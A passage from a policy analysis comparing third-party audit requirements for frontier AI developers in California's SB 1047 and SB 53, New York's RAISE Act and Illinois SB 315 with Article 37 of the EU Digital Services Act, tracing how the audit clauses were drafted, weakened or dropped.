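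Subdivision (e) would have required the developer to hire a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2026 to audit its compliance with the whole section. The auditor could easily have checked whether the company had published its protocol or named a senior person to enforce it. Judging whether the company had taken "reasonable care" would have been much harder. Courts usually apply that standard after an accident, but the auditor would have had to apply it to models that had not yet harmed anyone. The auditor could have used the considerations the bill listed for courts, such as how the developer's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

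The auditor would also have checked the developer against its own protocol, because the developer would have had a legal duty to implement it as written. The protocol would have had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them, so a promise to test models "thoroughly" would not have been enough.

The auditor had a right to unredacted materials "as necessary", but not to the model, the staff or the premises. The developer had to record its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, but the auditor could not have repeated them without access to the model.

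The auditor's report had to contain:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply;
- any instances of noncompliance, with any recommendations for improving the company's policies and processes;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance had real authority;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

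The bill required the developer to publish the audit report and send a copy to the state's Attorney General. The developer could redact both copies to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information, but had to show the Attorney General the unredacted version on request. The bill set no deadline for publication and did not require the developer to respond to the auditor's recommendations, whereas the DSA requires platforms to do so.

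### Rules and penalties for the auditors

SB 1047 barely defined auditor independence. It had no counterpart to the DSA's 12-month rule, ten-year limit or ban on contingent fees. Instead, it would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue binding audit rules by 1 January 2027 to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the rules.

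Under SB 1047, the rules for auditors would have been due a year after the audits began. Until then, auditors would have had only the bill's reference to "best practices for auditors", and there was no established practice for auditing frontier AI developers.

The EU had also left the details of its audit to a later regulation, but legislatures often do this. The California agency had to consider mostly American sources: federal and state law, the standards of self-regulatory and standard-setting bodies, and the views of interested groups. Its rules also had to be consistent with guidance from two federal bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. By contrast, its updates to the computing threshold had to reflect "national and international standards". The agency could have studied Article 37 of the DSA, but the bill did not direct it to.

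Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sued auditors as well as developers. An auditor who knowingly made a material misrepresentation, or who broke the audit rules intentionally or recklessly, would have faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million in total for related violations. These penalties would have covered more of an auditor's conduct than the DSA's do, although neither law would have penalized an auditor who was merely careless.

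These provisions contain several drafting errors. The penalty clause specifically names paragraph (6) of the audit provision, on the developer's duty to publish, although the drafters probably meant paragraph (7), on misrepresentation. It also ties the $50,000 limit to a section about the operators of computing clusters. Another cross-reference, which should direct auditors to the audit rules, cites the provision on computing thresholds instead. The intended scheme is still clear, but a lawyer could have used these errors in an auditor's defense.

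Under SB 1047, developers would have faced larger penalties than auditors, but only for violations that caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million for a $100 million training run. It rose to 30% for later violations. If a developer had never hired an auditor, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order it to do so, but probably could not have obtained a civil penalty. Auditors would therefore have been more exposed than developers to penalties for violations that harmed nobody.

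### From a release certificate to an annual audit

The proposed audit was quite different two months earlier. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed in *SB 1047* (2024) that, from 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from a third-party auditor before using or releasing a covered model. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors.

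The committee insisted that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". This was true in that the state would have accredited the auditors rather than approving models itself. But an accredited auditor could have stopped a release by refusing to issue the certificate, which no DSA auditor can do.

By August the legislature had removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill, along with the accreditation and the certificate, and had moved the start of the audits forward by two years. The new auditor would have reported on the developer every year but could not have blocked a release.

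These changes made the clause more like Article 37, which also provides for a yearly audit by a firm that needs no licence. But dropping a state body and its powers is also an obvious way to soften a bill, so the changes do not show that anyone had consulted Article 37. The drafters could not have learned from the DSA audits, because none of the reports were public when the two houses passed SB 1047 on 28 and 29 August 2024.

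The June version also contained the phrase "reasonable assurance", which is the level of confidence a DSA auditor must reach. In SB 1047, the developer's protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the company would not build a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The phrase is common in American law and business, so its use in the bill is not evidence of borrowing from the DSA. The August text replaced it with "reasonable care".

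### The veto

*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that bill, quotes at length from Newsom's reasons for vetoing the earlier SB 1047, and none of the quoted reasons concerns audits. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting.

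When he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face "severe consequences", but he wanted any law to rest on evidence about where the technology was heading. The veto blocked the bill's audit requirement and left open whether he would have accepted one in a different law.

### What the governor's working group recommended

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to report on how to regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June.

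The group started from the principle of "trust but verify". It valued transparency but did not think it was enough, because developers can disclose only what they know, and developers alone do not fully understand the risks of such a new technology. It cited the energy industry as an example, where companies' internal simulations had predicted serious harm years in advance. The group argued that independent assessment of that evidence could have helped policymakers limit the damage.

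The group saw three advantages in third-party evaluation. Thousands of people are willing to take part, far more than any company could employ. They come from more varied backgrounds than the developers and may notice risks that developers miss. They are also independent, which the group described as "a lack of commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers".

This describes external model evaluation better than a compliance audit. Thousands of volunteers can look for flaws in a model, but they can't search a company's confidential records to check whether it has kept its promises. The group also distinguished third parties from "second-party contractors", whom developers pay to evaluate their models. By that definition, an auditor hired by the developer may not be a third party.

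Other passages give more support to a compliance audit. The group wrote that third-party verification would let companies show that they follow best practices and might reduce their exposure to lawsuits. It also expected competition on safety to improve if outsiders verified what companies disclosed. The group did not endorse any bill, as the sponsors of SB 53 acknowledged.

### The audit added to SB 53

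Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to put the group's report into law. The bill did not require an audit when it came before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 16 July 2025. It required large developers to publish a safety and security protocol, publish a transparency report on each new model, and report serious incidents to the state. It also protected whistleblowers.

The committee considered this incomplete. It compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, which it described as requiring independent audits, and called this requirement "arguably the most significant difference" between the two. It noted that SB 1047 had also required audits. It therefore proposed an annual audit as one of six groups of amendments, saying that the audit implemented the working group's recommendations on third-party assessment. Wiener agreed to the amendments. The working group did want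 outside checks, but the kind it described most fully was not an audit.

Under the new section 22757.16, a large developer would have to retain "an independent third-party auditor" at least once a year from 1 January 2030. The auditor would report on whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, any instances of substantial noncompliance in the previous year, and any part of the protocol that was too unclear to determine compliance.

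Suppose a company promises in its protocol to test whether each of its models can help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards to any model that exceeds a certain threshold. It runs the tests, but it has set the threshold so high that no model it could build would reach it. An auditor under SB 53 would have found that the company had complied. SB 1047 would also have required the auditor to ask whether the company was taking reasonable care, and the auditor might well have decided that it was not.

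The duty to report unclear passages partly makes up for this weakness. If the company had promised only to test its models "regularly", the auditor would have had to report that nobody could check the promise. Companies could still have set themselves low standards. A DSA auditor handles vagueness by setting criteria for each obligation.

The committee seems to have wanted more from the audit than section 22757.16 required. It described auditors "evaluating whether appropriate methodologies are being used to mitigate catastrophic risks", but the section did not require the auditor to judge whether the company's methods were appropriate.

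#### Access, expertise and publication

The developer had to give the auditor all the documents it had produced to comply with the law and any other materials "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. As in SB 1047, the auditor had no express right to test the model. The auditor needed at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and one with technical expertise in the safety of foundation models. The DSA also allows for mixed teams, but a legislature that wanted to audit a technology company would probably have thought of combining the two skills without the DSA's example.

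SB 53's audit clause did not define "independent", ban consultancy work or set a standard of evidence. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 also did not require any agency to write audit rules.

The developer would have had to keep the full report for five years but not publish it. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor would have had to send the Attorney General a "high-level summary", which the bill exempted from California's public records law. The Attorney General's annual report would have included information from these summaries only in anonymised and aggregated form, so readers might have learned that a developer had broken its protocol but not which one. The public would have learned far more from full reports like the DSA's or redacted ones like SB 1047's.

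#### Penalties

The summary of the audit had to present its outcome fairly, and the auditor could not knowingly misrepresent or omit a material fact. These rules covered honesty about the findings but not the quality of the audit, so an auditor who examined very little and reported the few findings accurately would have broken neither. An auditor who broke the law faced a civil penalty of up to $10,000, whereas SB 1047 had set a limit of $50,000 for a first violation. Large accountancy firms charge far more than $10,000 to audit a big company, so the fear of losing a client might well have outweighed the fear of a penalty.

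A developer that deliberately skipped its audit would have faced a penalty of up to $100,000 if skipping it created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The maximum penalty was $10 million, for a developer that knowingly created such a risk through repeated violations.

### How the audit disappeared

Legislators removed the audit requirement within seven weeks. An Assembly analysis of the bill's 2 September version, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), repeats the July list of improvements based on the working group's report but leaves out the sixth, the audit. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, written that week, reported that legislators had cut the provision the week before, which suggests that they agreed the change on Friday 29 August. A second Assembly analysis, of the 5 September version (also the California Legislature's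 *SB 53* (2025)), lists "omitting the requirement for independent audits starting in 2030" first among the recent amendments but gives no reason for it.

The changes were so extensive that the bill had to return to the privacy committee on 11 September. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of that hearing, shows nobody mentioned the audit, although the same committee had proposed it in July. Wiener left it out when he went through the main changes. He said he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration", meaning the governor's office. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, said the final amendments had come from negotiations with the administration and stakeholders and had brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations.

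These statements suggest where the pressure came from, but not who asked for the audit clause to be removed or why. The governor's office had leverage because Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill. Technology companies were also lobbying. According to Transformer, they complained, mostly in Wiener's office, about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. An audit clause could have prompted at least the first two complaints. Neither the governor's office nor any company publicly took responsibility for removing it. Cost to the state is an unlikely reason, because developers would have paid the auditors and the first audits were more than four years away.

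The committee added the audit in July to follow the working group's report. If Billen's description covers the audit, he took the opposite view, that the September bill was closer to the report without it. Both views have some basis, because the group called for outside verification but did not describe a compliance audit by a paid firm.

The committee approved the amended bill by 12 votes to 1. The Senate gave final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

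### Third-party evaluators in the signed law

SB 53 does not require a developer to use an outside auditor or evaluator. A large frontier developer (one with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations) must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. In its transparency report on each new model, it must also disclose whether third parties took part in assessing the risks, but it can comply by reporting that none did.

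The July version would have required developers to publish much more about each outside assessor: how much time and access the assessor had before release, whether it was independent, and any limits the developer had placed on the assessment or on what the assessor could tell the public or government officials. Readers could have used these details to tell a serious evaluation from a token one. In September, the legislature simplified the disclosure rules. The result was close to the request of the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups, who had asked in July for a high-level summary of evaluations and of the involvement of third-party assessors, "if any".

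Another September amendment removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The July version had also barred developers from using contracts to stop outside firms that assessed catastrophic risk from reporting their concerns to the Attorney General. Outside evaluators usually work under contract, so the people the working group wanted more involved probably lost some legal protection.

In August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer described this as a way to avoid California's rules by following looser ones. However, the Code is stricter than SB 53 on outside evaluation, since SB 53 requires none.

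### Whether there were enough auditors

The main objection to the July clause was that nobody was ready to carry it out. Commenters on the working group's draft had cited an immature market for third-party evaluation, a lack of standards and measurement science, and difficulty getting access to models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that similar concerns had come up over other California AI auditing bills, including AB 1405.

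The committee replied that waiting for a disaster before requiring audits would benefit "no one except bad actors", and cited the energy industry as a warning. It also said that one proper role of government is to encourage useful markets that do not develop on their own. It set a start date of 2030, hoping to give firms four years to prepare. The think tank interface had made a similar argument about the EU's Code.

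A guaranteed start date would have given firms a reason to hire and train people, but it could not have produced standards. SB 1047 assigned the task of setting standards to a state agency, whereas under SB 53 the four years could have passed without anyone deciding what counted as a competent audit. Developers and their auditors might have decided that between themselves. The delay would not have given auditors access to models either, because the clause entitled them only to documents.

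The concerns about measurement science apply more to testing a model than to checking whether a company has kept its promises. An evaluator may not know how to measure a model's ability to deceive people, but a compliance auditor only has to find out whether the company ran the deception test in its protocol and acted on the result. This takes some technical knowledge, but it is much closer to what audit firms already do. By July 2025, such firms had completed a first round of DSA audits. Those audits suggest that firms would take on the work, but given Holznagel's criticisms, they are weaker evidence that firms would do it well. The objection was therefore stronger against the kind of evaluation the working group had praised than against the audit the legislature removed.

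Four years is also a long time in AI development. In the same analysis, the committee cited a projection that by 2030 some models would be trained with 10,000 times as much computing power as models in 2023. If that was right, most of the growth that worried the committee would have taken place before the first auditors began work.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Anthropic supported the final bill. In a letter included in the September analysis, the company wrote that SB 53 implemented "trust but verify" through disclosure requirements, without the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It argued that the law would hold developers to practices many of them already followed, and would prevent competition from pushing them to cut back on safety and disclosure. Anthropic did not mention the abandoned audit in the letter, so the letter is not evidence that the company had opposed the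 audit.

Transformer wrote that without the audit the bill had become more "trust" than "verify". In July the committee had compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Both criticisms were reasonable, because disclosure alone gives the public only the company's account of itself. Under the final bill, a company that breaks a commitment in its published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, but the Attorney General first has to find out about the violation.

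SB 53, as signed, leaves the state with two main ways to learn of violations. Companies must report critical safety incidents, and whistleblowers can come forward. Incident reports are of little use when a company skips a test and nothing goes wrong. A whistleblower could reveal the skipped test, but only if someone inside the company knew about it, recognised it as a violation and was willing to take a personal risk. An annual auditor would have routinely asked for the test results. The loss of that check is the main drawback of removing the audit requirement, even though the requirement was weak.

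Disclosure has some value even without an auditor. Transformer noted that published safety policies could later help courts decide what counts as reasonable care in AI development. Outsiders can also compare companies' commitments and ask why one company's are less strict.

### Evidence of the DSA and other models

The text of SB 1047 does not mention the DSA, and neither does the committee's July 2025 analysis of SB 53. No speaker at the September hearing mentioned it either. Billen came closest, warning that AI seemed to be following "the same path as unregulated social media", but he did not mention EU regulation of social media.

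The committee wrote that SB 53 drew inspiration from SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the working group's report in deciding which developers to cover. For the audit, it named SB 1047, the RAISE Act and the report, but no European law. It also did not mention the published DSA reports, which would have helped its argument that an audit duty can create a market. A committee that had Article 37 in mind would probably have used them.

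Neither bill used the DSA's distinctive terms or included graded audit opinions. The SB 1047 auditor could make recommendations, but the bill did not call them "operational" or require an implementation report.

The wording points more towards American financial regulation. The SB 53 clause required the auditor's summary to "fairly present, in all material respects, the outcome of the audit". When American accountants approve a company's financial statements, they write that the statements "present fairly, in all material respects," its financial position. The ban on misrepresenting or omitting "a material fact" also resembles the language of US securities law.

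SB 1047 had some of the same features. Besides the audit, it required a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance and describe how they had verified it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires senior officers to certify their company's financial reports, and it requires auditors of larger listed companies to report on those companies' internal controls. No drafter is on record as having copied these rules. But the shared phrase in SB 53 is more distinctive than anything that connects either bill to the DSA, so financial auditing is the more likely model.

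### The nine features in the two bills

The table compares the SB 1047 audit as the legislature passed it with the SB 53 audit as the committee proposed it in July 2025, because the signed version of SB 53 has no audit requirement.

| Feature | SB 1047 | SB 53, July 2025 | Compared with Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires and pays | The developer retains the auditor; no licence in the final text | The developer retains the auditor; no licence | Kept in both |
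| What is audited | The developer's legal duties, including the duty to follow its own protocol | Compliance with the developer's own protocol, and whether the protocol is clear enough to check | Largely kept in SB 1047; changed in SB 53 |
| Independence | An independent audit, with details left to state rules due by 2027 | "Independent", with no definition or further rules | Changed: no 12-month rule, ten-year limit or ban on contingent fees in either bill |
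| Access | Unredacted materials as necessary | Documents produced under the law and other materials reasonably necessary | Changed: no express right in either bill to test systems, question staff or enter premises |
| Method and assurance | Best practices, then state rules | Finding of substantial compliance; no audit standard | Changed: no required level of assurance in either bill |
| Form of the verdict | Detailed report signed by the lead auditor | Report on compliance and on unclear passages | Changed: no graded opinion in either bill |
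| Duty to respond | None, though the auditor may make recommendations | None | Absent from both |
| Publication | Redacted report, with no deadline | Summary to the Attorney General; only anonymised, aggregated information in the annual report | Kept in outline in SB 1047; much weaker in SB 53 |
| Sanctions | Developer: up to 10% of training compute cost, or 30% for later violations, only for actual harm or imminent risk; auditor: $50,000, then $100,000, up to $10 million in total | Developer: up to $10 million in the worst cases; auditor: up to $10,000 | Changed in both |

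## New York's RAISE Act: an audit proposed and dropped

New York's legislators had removed the independent audit requirement from the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act by 9 June 2025. They passed the bill without it on 12 June, before agreeing with Governor Kathy Hochul to rewrite most of the remaining text. When California's Assembly privacy committee proposed an annual audit for SB 53 that July, it mistakenly cited the RAISE Act as a bill that required independent audits.

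### The clause as introduced

Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the bill as A6453 on 5 March 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version, S6953, on 27 March. The audit clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is identical to the one in A6453. The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models.

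Section 1421 of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) set out the main duties of developers. They had to write and publish a safety and security protocol, put safeguards in place, keep records of their tests and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They also could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by conduct of an AI model that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

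Subdivision 4 would have required the developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the whole section, including the release ban as well as the paperwork. If a company had followed its protocol exactly but still released a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon, the auditor should have reported a violation.

The clause set no qualifications for auditors. It required an "independent" audit "consistent with best practices", without defining either term, and the bill gave no agency the power to write audit rules. Nothing expressly stopped a consultancy from auditing a protocol it had helped write, although the Attorney General could have argued that such an audit was not independent.

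The auditor could see unredacted materials "as necessary" but had no express right to test the model or question staff. The auditor's report had to assess the developer's internal controls and steps to comply, and list any violations with any recommendations. The lead auditor had to sign it. The developer had to publish the report, with redactions for public safety, national security, trade secrets or confidential information, and show the Attorney General the full version on request. The developer did not have to respond to the recommendations, and the bill set no deadline for publication.

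Developers would have had to hire an auditor once the law took effect, 90 days after enactment, or 90 days after they first met the spending threshold, if that was later. If Hochul had signed this version on 19 December 2025, the day she signed the eventual bill, the duty would have applied from 19 March 2026. The drafters allowed no time for a market of auditors to form, whereas the California committee planned to wait until 2030.

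A developer that skipped the audit would have risked a penalty of up to 5% of what it had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and up to 15% for later violations. A company that had spent $1 billion would have faced up to $50 million for a first violation and up to $150 million for later ones. The Attorney General would not have had to show that anyone had been harmed. The bill had no penalty for auditors.

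### Copied from California

The drafters took the clause largely from California's SB 1047. The audit report has the same four required parts in the same order, including the "empowerment" of senior personnel and the lead auditor's signature. MultiState's *The RAISE Act*, by a firm that tracks state legislation, described the New York bill as inspired by SB 1047. A June 2025 article in the National Law Review interpreted the bill as its drafters' attempt to answer specific criticisms of SB 1047.

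The New York drafters simplified the audit requirement by leaving out the state rules for auditors, the board that would have approved those rules and the penalties for dishonest auditors. This made the bill shorter and avoided creating a new state body, but it left "best practices" as the only standard for a kind of audit that hardly anyone had carried out.

Neither the original bill nor the version that passed mentions the DSA. The audit clause does not require the DSA's graded opinion or implementation report, and it addresses none of the problems exposed by the first DSA audits, which were already public. If Bores or Gounardes cited the DSA in a memorandum or an interview, that would show that they knew of it, but the wording would still have come from California.

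### Gone by 9 June

New York's legislature reprints a bill after each set of amendments and adds a letter to the bill's number. The Assembly printed version A on 16 May and version B on 9 June, according to Open States, a database of state legislation. PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* gives 3 June for the Senate's version A and 9 June for its version B.

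The B print has no audit clause. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced to New York* lists third-party audits under the number A6453A, which would mean that legislators removed the clause after 16 May. But the entry describes the bill's introduction on 5 March, so it may have the wrong letter. The safest conclusion is that legislators removed the audit between March and 9 June.

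Legislators also removed provisions that would have helped an outsider check a developer's work. The original bill required the protocol to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. In the B print, the Assembly replaced this with a vague requirement that the protocol "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the law. It also cut the whistleblower protections, which had covered contractors who assessed a model's risks, but kept the duty to record tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. Legislators replaced the percentage-based penalties with fixed limits of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

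The Senate passed this version by 58 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed it the same day. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* still listed third-party audits among the bill's requirements after the vote, although they had been removed. The California committee made the same mistake five weeks later, and the dropped clause, which New York had copied from California's vetoed bill, helped to justify a new audit clause in California.

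MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* records that the audit was in the original bill and not in the final law, but doesn't explain why it was removed. Opponents had objected to the bill as a whole. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a group of organisations told legislative leaders that it would "impose unworkable burdens on technology developers". An annual audit could plausibly be one of those burdens, but so could most of the provisions that legislators kept.

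### The rewrite agreed with the governor

New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it, and Governor Hochul used this practice to change the RAISE Act. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she proposed replacing the whole bill with the exact wording of California's weaker law, and legislators then negotiated some stricter measures back in. On 19 December 2025, she signed the bill passed in June. The agreed changes were introduced on 6 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). They became law on 27 March as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*).

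A9449, the Assembly's counterpart to S8828, repeals the June text and replaces it with a new article. The new article drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and the duty to keep replicable test records. It lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The June bill would have let the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division request a developer's protocol with only the redactions that federal law requires. The new article gives them no such right. Developers must keep the unredacted information for five years but do not have to hand it over.

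The audit was already gone when Hochul rewrote the bill, and her rewrite also removed much of what an auditor would have examined. The legislators' gains included a shorter deadline for incident reports than California's and a new state office, but not an audit. The negotiation started from California's text, which had no audit clause because California had already dropped its own audit requirement.

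### What developers must do from 2027

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the final text from the New York State Assembly, most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, which it defines by the same thresholds as California's law. They must publish and follow a frontier AI framework covering ten topics, from risk thresholds to the security of model weights. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the results.

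All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could matter a great deal because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before anyone outside can test it.

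Large developers also have to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. They must renew the statement every two years. The state can charge $1,000 for each day a statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened a portal where companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January.

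### What the state office can verify

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, implements the law. The developers cover DIGIT's costs through a shared levy. DIGIT has one advantage over a privately hired auditor, because a developer that dislikes its questions cannot replace it.

DIGIT can check whether a company's documents are complete and consistent, but it has much less power to find out whether they are true. It can see whether a framework omits one of the ten topics, whether a company has missed a quarterly summary, or whether an incident report contradicts an earlier assurance about a model's safeguards.

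Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every model for help with biological weapons, skips the test for one model, and publishes a summary implying that it ran the test. The company has broken the law twice, by departing from its framework and by misleading the public. DIGIT receives only the published summary, and the RAISE Act gives it no express right to demand the test results, question the staff or examine the model. The Attorney General could obtain such evidence in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect the company.

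DIGIT could reduce this problem through rulemaking. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including requiring companies to send their frameworks directly to the office. It might also ask for more detail about tests, which would make it harder for a company to be vague, but the company would still supply the information. A rule requiring an outside audit would be harder to defend in court, because DIGIT's rulemaking power concerns reporting and publication.

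The public will see only part of what DIGIT receives, because incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2028 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

New York has since set up two bodies that may be able to examine AI developers more closely. The governor has launched a centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital. According to The Paypers, it will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The centre could test any model on public sale, but the RAISE Act does not oblige developers to give it deeper access. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

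### The remaining role for outside assessors

The law mentions outside assessors twice. A large developer must describe in its framework how it handles "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and how well its safeguards work. It must also summarise in each transparency report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, though, as in California, it may report that none were.

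The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists the use of third parties among the practices that developers must describe and follow. This is accurate for a company that has promised to use them. If its framework says that a third party will test each new model, and it releases one without that test, the Attorney General can seek a penalty. A company can avoid this risk by making no such promise, so the law slightly discourages firm commitments.

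On 15 May, Gounardes introduced a bill to restore a stronger check, S10373 (New York State Senate, 2026). It would require each large developer to hire a "third party verifier" every year. The verifier would report on whether the developer had complied with its framework and where the framework was too unclear to judge. It would also check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its statements to the public and officials matched the verifier's findings. In the example above, the verifier should discover both the skipped test and the misleading summary.

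The bill also addresses most of the gaps in the 2025 clause. Developers could not make a verifier's pay depend on its findings, and until 2029 neither could hold a financial stake in the other. DIGIT would have until July 2028 to set rules on expertise, conflicts of interest and access, and from 2029 developers could hire only verifiers it had accredited. The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing, and officials could inspect the full report. The scheme is more detailed than the original audit but covers less, because the verifier would check the company against the company's own framework and would not have to judge whether its models were safe enough to release.

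The ban on contingent fees matches Article 37 of the DSA, but it could equally come from financial auditing. Accreditation departs from the DSA. According to Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, the bill was still in committee in July 2026 and had a companion bill in the Assembly.

### The nine features in the RAISE Act

The table compares the audit clause of March 2025 with the law that takes effect in 2027.

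| Feature | As introduced, March 2025 | As enacted | Compared with Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires and pays | The developer retains the auditor; no licence | No auditor; developers fund the state office | Kept at first, then absent |
| What is audited | All duties in the main section, including the ban on releasing dangerous models | No audit; the office reviews incident reports | Largely kept at first, then absent |
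| Independence | "Independent", with no definition | No rules for outside assessors | Changed, then absent |
| Access | Unredacted materials as necessary | The office receives reports and summaries; no express right to test models, question staff or enter premises | Changed, then absent |
| Method and assurance | Best practices; no required level of assurance | None | Changed, then absent |
| Form of the verdict | Detailed report signed by the lead auditor; no grade | None | Changed, then absent |
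| Duty to respond | None | None | Absent from both |
| Publication | Redacted audit report, with no deadline | The developer's own framework and transparency reports | Kept in outline, then absent |
| Sanctions | Developer: up to 5% of training compute cost, then 15%; auditor: none | Developer: up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaches of its reporting duties or framework | Changed in both |

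## Illinois SB 315: the first enacted annual audit

Illinois enacted the kind of audit that California and New York had dropped from their bills. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill (SB) 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the date as 7 July in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and describes the audit as having "no analog in California or New York law". That is true of the laws those states enacted, but their earlier bills contained similar audits and supplied most of the wording.

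### What the auditor checks

From 1 January 2028, Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with Section 10. The thresholds are the same as California's, including group revenue above $500 million. The audit duty is unchanged from the engrossed version, which the Senate sent to the House in May.

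Under Section 10, the developer must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it every year. It must publish a transparency report with each new model, and normally send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

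The ban on misleading statements makes the Illinois audit broader than the one proposed for California's SB 53 in July 2025, which covered only the company's own protocol. Suppose a company announces that its safeguards stop a model from helping with biological weapons, but its own tests show that they often fail. An Illinois auditor should report this even if the company has followed its framework exactly. But the Act does not forbid the release of dangerous models or require reasonable care, so a company with a weak framework and honest public statements can pass the audit.

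The audit does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections of the Act. The framework must cover how the company identifies and responds to safety incidents, so the auditor will see some of this work, but the auditor need not check whether the company reported an incident to the state within the required 72 hours. The law firm Cooley describes the auditor as checking compliance with the whole Act, which is a broader audit than the text requires.

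### Who may do the audit

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accountancy firm can therefore qualify by working with specialists, but it probably needs to have done so before it is hired for the audit.

A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest" or set a minimum, so even a small shareholding could disqualify a firm. Fees for other work probably don't count as a financial interest, which usually means a stake such as shares or a loan. A consultancy might therefore be allowed to help write a framework and audit it later the same year. The Attorney General could argue that such an audit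 was not "independent", but the Act does not specifically ban this arrangement.

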